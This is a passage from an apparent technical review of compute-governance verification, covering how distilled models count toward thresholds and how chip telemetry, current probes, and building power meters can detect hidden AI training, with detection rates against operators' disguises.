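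A student may also test positive because it picked up the teacher's text from public web pages or learned from another student of the same teacher. A positive result doesn't show how much computation the distillation took or who did it.

### Counting both ends

If a rule counted the computation used to generate the student's training data, the total for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would rise by only a fifth. Counting the teacher's training would add far more, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to account for the teacher without adding up all the computation. They suggest that a rule could cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models, because by their estimate distillation reduces the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten.

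The factor of ten is weakly supported because it comes largely from comparing the sizes of students and teachers, and most of the paper's examples are old, small models. The ratio also depends heavily on the model the student starts from. Distilling the DeepSeek student took about a two-thousandth of the teacher's computation, but with Qwen's pretraining included, the student's total was nearly as large as the teacher's. The paper's first proposal avoids this problem but, like adding the teacher's training to the total, would cover many harmless small models.

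Another objection to counting the teacher's inference is that one answer can serve several purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers the answers, and kept at least some of the answers for training. Those answers became training data only when somebody decided to save them. A rule could count the inference when the text enters a declared training set, but it would then need to specify whether the full amount counts toward each of six students that share one dataset. The EU's preamble includes synthetic data in a model's total but doesn't settle this question.

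Anthropic notes in its February account that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. This leaves no query log with any outside company. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never release it, and use it only to produce students below the threshold. Outsiders couldn't query the teacher to compare it with its students, so they would have to find its training run, hear about it from an employee, or inspect the company's internal records.

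Those records are only as reliable as the operator that keeps them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference. It finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but that none is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

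## Telling training from inference on a single chip or server

A running chip draws current even if its operator falsifies the records. Several studies published in 2026 tested whether that current, or the readings a chip reports about itself, can show that the chip is training a model. They usually can on ordinary jobs, but detection is much harder when the operator deliberately disguises the training or when very large numbers of chips are involved.

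### Why training leaves a trace

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because of the backward pass, so it uses roughly three times as much energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a constraint that an operator cannot remove by disguising the workload. The operator can spread the extra energy use over a longer time or do less training, but cannot update the weights without using the energy the backward pass requires.

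A verifier can't use the threefold ratio directly, though, because outsiders don't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip running inference uses about as much energy as one training on a third as many tokens.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic gives more information, but it depends on which part of inference the chip is doing. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (2026) reports memory traffic in both phases for Mistral 7B, whose weights take up 13.5 gibibytes. During decoding, the chip read nearly all the weights again for every token, which works out to about one FLOP per byte. During prefill of a 1,510-token prompt, it read 38.2 gibibytes in total, which works out to roughly 500 FLOP per byte. Training also processes many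 tokens together, so it looks much more like prefill than decoding.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, including prefill, decoding and image recognition, to check how often such workloads could be mistaken for training. In 101 of them (35.3%), the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training. A verifier therefore has to look at how the chip's activity changes over time.

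The optimiser update is the easiest change to recognise. For every weight, the chip fetches the gradient and the running averages from memory, does a few simple operations and writes the results back. The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for data, so the chip draws less power. A training job's power draw therefore stays high during the long forward and backward passes and dips briefly during each update.

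### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over the chip's connection to its server. They took each reading once a second, which did not measurably slow the chip. The readings don't include the model's weights or training data, so a company could share these readings without revealing much about its work.

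Rahman works at MIRI, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the study's method as one of several that could help states check how rivals use their chips, even rivals they don't trust.

The study covers 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from one for laptops to the B200, a recent one for data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. They divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

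The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not seen. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. A verifier also wouldn't need examples from every kind of chip, since a classifier that had learned from eight of the nine chip models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. Classifiers that had learned from a single consumer chip were much less reliable, and were often less than 50% accurate on data centre chips.

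Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against an operator who wants to avoid detection. Over five rounds, they invented disguises, added examples of them to the classifier's data and then invented better ones. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A more realistic test left out one of the 20 families of disguise at a time and measured how often the classifier detected the missing family. The average detection rate was 92.2%, but five families were below 90%: 43%, 59%, 80%, 87% and 87%.

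The 43% figure and one of the 87% figures come from the last round, in which the operator knew how the previous version of the classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari call that a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, an online essay, argues that it is the expected case, because two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector before signing a treaty, so the operator would have a copy from the start. That seems right for a treaty, and it makes the 43–87% range more relevant than the average. A cloud company watching its own customers could keep its classifier secret. The essay suggests that treaty inspectors could at least keep the timing of their measurements secret and change it for each audit.

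Disguises worked much worse on several chips at once. Rahman and Tajdari tried four families of disguise on servers with up to eight chips, and the classifier detected each at least 99.6% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that family. They attribute this to the constant exchange of data between chips during training. None of the nine counters measures the direct links between chips, so the classifier must have detected the exchange indirectly, perhaps through its effect on power. The result is encouraging because the runs that matter most use many chips. But a frontier run uses thousands of chips, and the largest model trained in the study had 70 billion parameters.

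A more basic weakness of the counters is that the operator controls the software that reads them. All of these results assume that something in the hardware stops the operator from sending false values.

An ordinary power meter can provide a partial check on the counters. For 49 jobs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also recorded the power at the wall socket with a household smart plug. For undisguised jobs, wall power rose almost watt for watt with the power the chip reported. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, which raised the power drawn by the rest of the machine from a normal 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. The plug recorded this extra power, which the chip's counters don't measure.

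### Clamping a probe to the power cable

A verifier who distrusts the counters can measure the chip's current directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cable that powers an H200. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, so it needs no software on the chip, and the operator can change its readings only by changing what the chip does. But somebody has to install and guard the probe.

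They recorded 930 traces of ordinary work, each five seconds long, at about 10 million samples a second. The traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, copying data and sitting idle. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. On language models it had not been trained on, it classified 97% of traces correctly among the three classes, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

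Cheaper equipment might do nearly as well. Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz, and when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only to about 95%.

The experiment probably makes the problem look easier than it would be at a large site, because all the traces came from one chip and every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update. Updates can be much further apart in a large pretraining run. For example, a model with 32 billion parameters training on 1,024 H100s at 40% utilisation, with 60 million tokens per batch (the upper end of recent practice), would update its weights about once every 28 seconds. Most five-second traces of that run would contain no update, so the classifier would have to rely on the forward and backward passes unless the recordings were longer.

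The inference traces, however, were a fairly hard comparison. They all came from forward passes over a batch of text, like prefill, which resembles training more than decoding does. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no decoding, although a chatbot's chips spend much of their time on it.

### Why LoRA is the hardest case

Operators can disguise training by changing its timing or mixing it with permitted work. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, these methods reduced training throughput by 28–69% compared with undisguised full fine-tuning, so a job that would normally take ten days would take between 14 and 33. That is a long delay for a company racing its competitors, but according to the essay on white-box evasion, it wouldn't stop someone who is preparing to do serious harm and is willing to wait.

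Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 disguised traces, using four disguises on all 17 models. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned only from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under every disguise except LoRA, where it caught 48–88% (a 95% interval that reflects differences between models). Rahman and Tajdari's 43% was also for LoRA.

LoRA is hard to detect because the optimiser updates only the added matrices. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this can mean updating nearly 2,700 times less data, so the dip in power is correspondingly short. LoRA's lighter backward pass and low memory use also weaken the other signs of training. When the job also contained a lot of inference, the update took up only about 1% of a five-second trace, or 50 milliseconds. Such a brief update hardly changes statistics calculated over the whole trace, and a counter read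 once a second can miss it altogether.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second test that looks for the dip itself. If e is the strength of the current signal, measured every half millisecond, and ē is its average over 20 milliseconds, the depth of the deepest dip is

$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar{e}(t)}{\text{median}(e)}$$

A steady signal gives a depth near 0. In the disguised LoRA traces the median depth was about 0.68, meaning the signal briefly fell to about a third of its usual strength. A chip that pauses for lack of work also produces a dip, but with a different mix of frequencies, so the test checks the frequencies too. If the classifier has labelled a trace as inference and the test finds a deep dip with the right mix of frequencies, the label changes to training.

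This raised detection of disguised LoRA from 48–88% to 98–100%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the cutoff just high enough to avoid extra false alarms on the ordinary inference and non-AI traces they used for calibration, but the test did produce some on traces they had held out. They had not yet tried disguises designed to defeat the new test. An operator who knew about the test might find one, as happened repeatedly in Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds.

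### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A verifier does not need to anticipate disguises if it learns what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with the same kind of probe. The operator declares what the chip will run, and the verifier records examples of that work. The verifier then fits an isolation forest, a model that scores how unusual a piece of data is, using only these recordings and no examples of training workloads.

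The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second training windows for every disguise that Kimpson tried. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of the last five windows were flagged. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, typically three seconds after the training began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

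These numbers are better than those of the other two studies, but they come from an easier test. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters and did not try the form of LoRA that had caused the most trouble. The chip was decoding for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarm during decoding, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six alarms an hour.

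The quality of the recordings also limits how well the check works. When Kimpson left a kind of declared work out of them, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, which is annoying but obvious. Other mistakes were harder to notice. The verifier uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to decide how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. When idling was in the second set but not the first, the cutoff rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so from outside it seemed to be working perfectly. Including training in either set can make the monitor miss episodes in much the same way.

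Kimpson concludes that inspectors have to watch while the recordings are made, and should later run some training themselves to confirm that the monitor flags it. The recordings also have to cover several days, because with a short reference from one decoding run, the monitor flagged 29% of the decoding on other days. A real data centre that serves dozens of models would need many more recordings than this experiment did, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows.

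### Profiling counters and timing probes

Chips can provide more detail than the nine basic counters. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses profiling counters, which programmers normally use to find out why code is slow. These record, among other things, how much arithmetic and memory traffic each small step of a program involves. According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* uses 24 such counters, identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, and makes the job take 13 to 54 times as long.

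Wave's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a model being served is at least, or at most, as large as the operator claims. A customer could use this to make sure that a cloud company hadn't substituted a smaller model, and a treaty might need the same check, but it doesn't separate training from inference. The slowdown rules out constant use, though an inspector could run the check for a few seconds at a time. The slowdown may come more from the profiling software than from the counters. In the GB10 study, a separate program read the chip's memory-traffic counters while a job ran, and the job's median time changed by at most 0.53%, less than the normal variation between runs.

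Both kinds of counter require the verifier to trust the chip's readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that would work even if the operator had modified both the chip and the computer around it. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. They tried three kinds of calculation that stress different parts of the chip: a trial-and-error search, a long chain of steps that the chip must do in order, and large matrix multiplications.

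The fourth probe tests memory by having the verifier fill 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, the verifier asks a question that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there. When the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out and visibly delayed the answer.

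The three calculation probes used noticeable power and slowed the chip's other work. The memory probe barely affected speed or power use, but it occupied three quarters of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, which an honest operator would presumably want to use. Monfared and colleagues ran the probes only alongside inference, so the results show that the probes can detect a busy chip, but not that they can identify its workload. They also did not set cutoffs or measure error rates. For now, these probes are better suited to checking that a supposedly unused chip is idle.

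| | What the method distinguishes | Result | Cost to the chip's other work | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training from everything else | 98.2% accuracy | None measurable | The chip's counters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | None from the probe | The probe |
| Kimpson | Declared from undeclared work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | None from the probe | The probe and the recordings |
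| Xu and colleagues | Kinds and sizes of served models | 87–93% accuracy | 13 to 54 times the running time | The chip's counters |
| Monfared and colleagues | Busy from idle chips | No error rates | Lower speed, or 60 gigabytes of memory | Neither the chip nor the server |

### From one chip to 100,000

An accuracy of 98% sounds high, but most chips in a data centre will not be breaking any rule. Suppose that a site has 100,000 chips, that 100 of them are training illicitly and that the rest are doing inference or non-AI work. The verifier applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to one 30-second window from each chip. It flags 99 of the 100 illicit chips, and 3.06% of the other 99,900, or about 3,060. The chance that a flagged chip is really training is

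$$\frac{100 \times 0.989}{100 \times 0.989 + 99{,}900 \times 0.0306} \approx 3.1\%$$

In the study, 97.4% of the flagged windows were training. The classifier is the same, but well over half of the study's runs were training, compared with one chip in a thousand here.

Checking each chip in three windows instead of one can reduce false flags. If errors in different windows were independent, a permitted chip would be flagged in all three with a probability of only 0.0306³, or about 1 in 35,000. In the fourth column of the table, half of the errors are instead assumed to come from chips whose permitted work always looks like training.

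| Windows that must all be flagged | Illicit chips caught | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if half of them persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3,057 | 3,057 |
| 2 | 98 | 94 | 1,552 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 1,529 |

Checking three times removes nearly all false alarms if the errors are independent, but if the same errors recur at each check, the number of false alarms never falls below about 1,500, however often the verifier repeats it.

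There is good evidence that many errors persist across windows. The windows in Rahman and Tajdari's study overlap by half, so neighbouring windows share data, and a job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. Kimpson's results include two errors that occurred in every window, so longer observation would not have corrected them. They involve two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, one that had learned from disguised training and one that had not. On Kimpson's recordings, the first version detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The second mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill, but missed one of the three hidden runs in every window.

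An inspector may only have to investigate persistent errors once. Large operators run the same program on thousands of chips, so 3,000 false alarms might come from a handful of jobs. Once the inspector has identified those jobs, they can be added to the classifier's examples. But the inspector must first establish that a job is harmless, or an operator could get the classifier to accept training as normal.

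Checking chips in groups could also help. If the 100 illicit chips are working together, nearly all will be flagged at once, while an ordinary group of 100 would have about three flags if the errors were independent. A single harmless job that looks like training could still cause all 100 chips in a group to be flagged, but the verifier would then investigate one group instead of 100 separate chips.

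Continuous monitoring needs a much lower error rate than a single inspection because it tests every chip thousands of times a day, and each test can raise a false alarm. At Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even if it were a hundred times lower, inspectors would still have over 100 alarms an hour to check.

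All of these calculations also assume the published error rates would hold in a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's examples of permitted work do not include a server handling many users at once or the routine processing of large datasets, both of which are common. They note that a verifier can change how confident the classifier must be before it flags a chip. A stricter setting would cause fewer false alarms but miss more of the disguised training, which looks the least like training.

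### What the label means

Even a perfect classifier would only show whether a chip is training, not how capable the model is, what data it is learning from or how much computation it has already used. Rahman and Tajdari's examples of training include small image classifiers and language models with tens of billions of parameters, and the correct label is the same for all of them. The classifier would also miss some work that contributes to training, because a chip that only generates rollouts for RL, or text for a student model, is doing inference.

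An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the chip's work doesn't match the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them, so an alarm doesn't prove that a model learned anything. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions rather than an immediate accusation.

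In the example of 100,000 chips, nobody was fine-tuning with permission. If businesses, universities and hospitals were using 5,000 of the chips for permitted fine-tuning, the classifier would flag about 4,945 of these, fifty times as many as the illicit ones. Those labels would be correct, but an inspector couldn't tell from them which 100 chips were breaking the rules.

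## What a building's power meter reveals about the work inside

Installing and guarding a current probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a huge job. One meter on a building's power supply would be far cheaper, and the operator couldn't change its readings through software. But that meter measures the whole building, so the 50-millisecond dip that reveals training on a single chip would be lost in the total power draw. The meter can only detect changes that thousands of chips make together, and large training runs cause one about once a second.

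### Thousands of chips in step

In a large run, each chip works on its own part of the batch, and then the chips exchange gradients so that they all make the same update. They draw nearly full power while they calculate. During the exchange, their arithmetic units are mostly idle and the power falls. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is over, so the dips coincide and the building's power rises and falls with them. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating.

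The time between dips is roughly the time one step takes. For a model that uses N parameters per token and a batch of B tokens, this is

$$T = \frac{6NB}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

With 100 billion parameters, a batch of 60 million tokens and 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, T is about 0.9 seconds. The 1,024-chip run in the previous section, which took 28 seconds per step with the same batch, would take 1.9 seconds with a batch of 4 million tokens. Steps of about a second are therefore typical of very large runs, but the time varies. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from a second or less to a few tens of seconds. In the paper's recording of a large H100 job at Microsoft, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

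Programmers try to overlap the exchange with calculation, which makes the dips shallower, but Choukse and colleagues say that most large jobs still have a significant pause at the end of each step. Training also stops now and then to save a copy of the model. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), power drops steeply during these saves and shoots back up tens of seconds later.

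### Why serving users has no steady rhythm

A chatbot's servers also repeat a cycle, running one forward pass for every token they generate. But users' requests start and finish at different times, so the amount of work changes from one pass to the next. More importantly, the servers don't wait for each other. One group of chips may be at a peak in power use while another is in a dip, so these swings largely cancel out in the building's total.

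When the power draws of n groups of chips fluctuate independently, their total fluctuates only √n times as much as one group's, compared with n times as much when they fluctuate in step. If 100,000 chips serve users in 12,500 independent groups of eight, their combined fluctuation is about 8 × √12,500, or 890 chips' worth of power. The same chips in a single training run would fluctuate by 100,000 chips' worth, over a hundred times as much.

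### What engineers have measured

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best public data. The team, at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, recorded the power of four-H100 servers ten times a second.

The fine-tuning job used LoRA on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Power rose and fell as the chips alternated between calculating and exchanging data, and the variation grew eightfold as the number of servers increased from two to sixteen. This is the growth expected from chips working in step; with independent servers, the variation would have grown less than threefold. However, the measure of variation covers the whole job, so it also includes startup and pauses to test the model, which all the servers did together. The swings were visible even though LoRA is the hardest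 kind of training to detect on a single chip. But the settings may have exaggerated them, because each chip processed only one example per step and often had to wait for data from the server's ordinary memory.

Training an image generator produced even larger swings, between about 12 and 48 kilowatts on sixteen servers, especially while the program was testing the model. Inference with another 70-billion-parameter Llama model levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts per server under a steady stream of requests, with occasional sudden drops. Vercellino and colleagues measured inference on only one server at a time, so it is unclear from their data how well the fluctuations of many servers cancel out.

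They also used these recordings to simulate whole buildings, but in one-minute steps, which are too long to show a one-second rhythm. Demand in the simulated inference building mostly followed its users' day, rising after 9 am and falling after 10 pm.

Reports from real sites confirm that the power swings reach the building's supply and the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip. When one pretraining job takes up most of the cluster, the dips in the chips' power draw add up to swings large enough to endanger the grid and possibly the site's own equipment.

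Engineers at Dominion Energy, an American utility, noticed power swings at a substation serving a data centre after a nearby line had gone out of service. The swings at first looked like grid instability, but Vanfretti (2026) analysed a longer stretch of data and concluded that the load itself was cycling. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, put the frequency at about 0.40 hertz. The utility's instruments had therefore recorded a cycle that came from inside a customer's building, though no one could identify the program behind it from that record.

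Many grids already have suitable instruments called phasor measurement units, which utilities use to watch for disturbances. These typically report 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, finds them highly effective for slow oscillations and less accurate for fast ones. The records that utilities use to compare planned with actual demand aren't useful here, because each covers 5 to 15 minutes.

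### Finding a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a test for hidden training based on this rhythm. (Kimpson also built the single-chip monitor in the previous section.) They had no recordings from a real building, so they simulated one using a model of training that Ko and Zhu (2025) developed to study the power grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*.

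The simulated building runs one dominant job and eight small ones. The dominant job is training in the guilty version and inference in the innocent version, and the small jobs are the same in both. The last column of the table multiplies each job's share of the power by its average dip.

| Job | Share of peak power | Rhythm | Average dip | Swing, as a share of the total peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
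| Dominant training run | 90% | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 30% | 27% |
| Each of four small training runs | 1.25% | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 30% | 0.4% |
| Each of four fine-tuning runs | 1.25% | 0.3–0.7 Hz | 80% | 1% |

Ko and Zhu had no model of inference's power use, so Kimpson and colleagues made one. It combines a constant base load, random fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies, and short bursts when the servers read new prompts. They deliberately made it noisy by treating all the inference as one big server, so that fluctuations from separate servers don't cancel out. In their model, inference therefore fluctuates more than training does at the frequencies they search, but without a steady rhythm.

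A standard test for a rhythm looks for a sharp peak at one frequency. That fails on real training runs because the length of a step changes. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole job for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which both have to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes:

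1. They cut five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, they measure the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
3. They look for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around much.

The score of the best path is

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_{k_j,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{36}\left|k_j - k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

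where k_j is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, from 1 to 23, and L is the logarithm of the relative strength there. Each step to a neighbouring frequency costs one point, so following a drifting rhythm is worthwhile only if the signal is strong enough. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the computer doesn't have to try them all. It finds the best path to each frequency in one frame, extends those paths to the next frame, and keeps only the best one to each frequency again. This is called the Viterbi algorithm.

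The tracker finds a best path even in noise, so the alarm level was set at a score that only 1% of five-minute traces without a training run exceeded. At that level, the tracker detected every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 hertz, the largest drift tested. A standard test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 hertz.

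The meter has to be fast, but it doesn't have to be very good otherwise. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. It fell to 32% with a one-second average, however often the meter reported, because averaging over a whole cycle removes the cycle. This rules out some equipment that sites already have, such as the power supplies in Meta's racks. They average their readings over one second, so a one-second rhythm would largely disappear from their logs.

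A day has 288 five-minute windows, so at a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a building with nothing to detect would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows. Their method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days with nothing to detect.

They also tested ways operators could hide their training. The strongest escaped detection in 13% of runs after a day, and needed 93% more computation to train the model equally well. They measured that increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a frontier run.

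### Why small runs stay in the background

The study is encouraging for detecting pretraining, but much less so for post-training. The tracker is designed to detect a job that takes 90% of the building's computing load, and the simulation counts all fine-tuning as innocent background. The tracker is therefore trained to treat a building with eight small runs and no dominant one as normal. If one of those eight runs broke the rules, the alarm would go off in about 1% of windows, the same rate as if none did.

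The small runs also seem to have hardly any effect on the score. When Kimpson and colleagues removed them from the innocent building and set the alarm level again, detection rates changed by at most two percentage points. A better method might still find them, but the study gives no evidence that one could.

Many post-training runs would be smaller still. The 100 H100s that could reach MIRI's post-training limit in a month would draw 140 kilowatts. That is less than 0.1% of the power at a site the size of Meta's, or about a thirteenth of the share each background run drew in the simulation.

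Fine-tuning's slower rhythm wouldn't identify it either. The two ranges overlap between 0.5 and 0.7 hertz, so a verifier who found a rhythm of 0.6 hertz couldn't tell which kind of run it came from. The slower range also needn't hold for every fine-tuning run. Ko and Zhu took it from measurements of servers, and the formula above shows that the rhythm depends on the batch, the model and the number of chips.

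The simulation's 80% dip for fine-tuning is probably too large for a small run. A job on one chip has no gradients to exchange, and when Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the chip's power rose and fell by only about 0.4% with each step. Ko and Zhu also say that power hardly fluctuates late in fine-tuning. They attribute this to lower learning rates, but that explanation is doubtful because the learning rate only changes how far each update moves the weights. If they are right about the pattern, though, the simulation shows fine-tuning when it is easiest to detect.

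A verifier would have a better chance of detecting the run if the meters were closer to the chips. Meta's site has main switchboards of about 3 megawatts, which feed panels that can each supply up to 197.5 kilowatts. The 140-kilowatt run would be about 5% of the load on a switchboard, but could be most of the load on a panel. Metering a 150-megawatt site at the panel level would take at least 760 meters. If the error rates stayed the same, these would raise about 2,200 false alarms a day from single windows, or about one a day with the combined test. The meters would also respond the same way to permitted fine-tuning.

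Even a clear rhythm in the power draw doesn't show how much computation a run involves. The verifier would have to estimate that from the run's energy use. The study also doesn't cover training that runs without synchronizing all its chips, such as asynchronous RL.

### Other things that pulse

Kimpson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its reliance on simulated data. Ko and Zhu based the training part on published measurements, but couldn't test it against data from a real building because operators keep that data secret. Nobody has checked the inference part against measurements. The problem is widespread. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave as electrical loads, and found no model of a specific site that had correctly predicted a new, measured disturbance.

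The simulated training's power draw may vary too little. It dips by 30% on average, whereas *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) includes a real training profile that falls by half about once a second. Real inference might also be more regular than the simulation assumes. Servers that only read prompts, or that work through a large batch of documents overnight, repeat similar forward passes, so their power draw could rise and fall regularly too.

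Kimpson and colleagues simulated some non-training loads of this kind, including inference requests that arrive in regular bursts and a hardware controller that keeps adjusting the power. The verifier's classifier combined eight measurements, including the tracker's score, but it still labelled these loads as training at least 97% of the time. The A100's power management is a real controller of this kind, and it produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the chip's load varied. Across thousands of separate chips, though, these rhythms should mostly cancel out.

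Several permitted training runs might also look like one large run on the power meter. The timing of separate jobs is normally independent, but *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) proposes a way that jobs under a shared power limit could synchronize. The limit slows jobs only while they are calculating, so each job's timing comes to depend on the others'. If the jobs synchronized, their power swings would add up fully instead of partly cancelling.

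Physicists searching for gravitational waves have a similar problem, so they keep a list of the rhythms their own instruments produce. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers do the same for each building. Verifiers would have to go inside and study the equipment to make the list, which makes an outside meter less appealing.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

An honest operator may remove the rhythm for reasons unrelated to verification. Repeated power swings can make distant parts of a grid oscillate against each other or, at higher frequencies, damage turbine shafts. Utilities have started to set limits. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, Southern Company, another American utility, allows a site's power to fluctuate by at most 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz.

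A large run would exceed that. If power drops by 2P at each dip and is high for a fraction D of each cycle, Krajacic and colleagues give the strength of the main rhythm as

$$A = \frac{4P}{\pi}\sin(\pi D)$$

The run on 100,000 H100s draws 140 megawatts, so a 30% dip is 42 megawatts. If power is high for 70% of each cycle, A is about 22 megawatts. The operator would have to cut A by a little more than half.

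Removing about half the signal around the rhythm probably wouldn't hide the run. Kimpson and colleagues found that equipment that did this reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Equipment that removed 90–100% of that signal near the middle of the range lowered detection to 45–63%.

Some operators already smooth their power draw more than that limit would require. Meta's engineers wrote a program that gives the chips filler work during the pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the pulses across a large training cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%. NVIDIA's GB200 offers a similar built-in function that keeps a chip's power above a set minimum. Choukse and colleagues simulated this function with a high minimum on the job they had recorded, and found that the job used 10.5% more energy. They also recommend putting batteries or similar storage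 in the racks, which would waste little energy because they charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks.

A verifier can detect training more easily when batteries smooth the building's power than when the chips do. The batteries have to charge and discharge in time with the training, so a meter on them, or between them and the chips, would still record its rhythm. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs many more meters. If the chips do the smoothing themselves, an outside meter has no unsmoothed power to measure, and the verifier has to find other evidence. A flat reading therefore doesn't rule out training, and it isn't a sign of cheating either, since smoothing benefits the grid.

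## How tightly energy records bound the amount of computation

MIRI's post-training limit is 10²³ FLOP. A site allowed to fine-tune can show every sign of training and still comply, so the verifier has to find out how much computation took place. Energy looks like a promising measure because every operation uses some, and an operator can't falsify a meter that the verifier controls.

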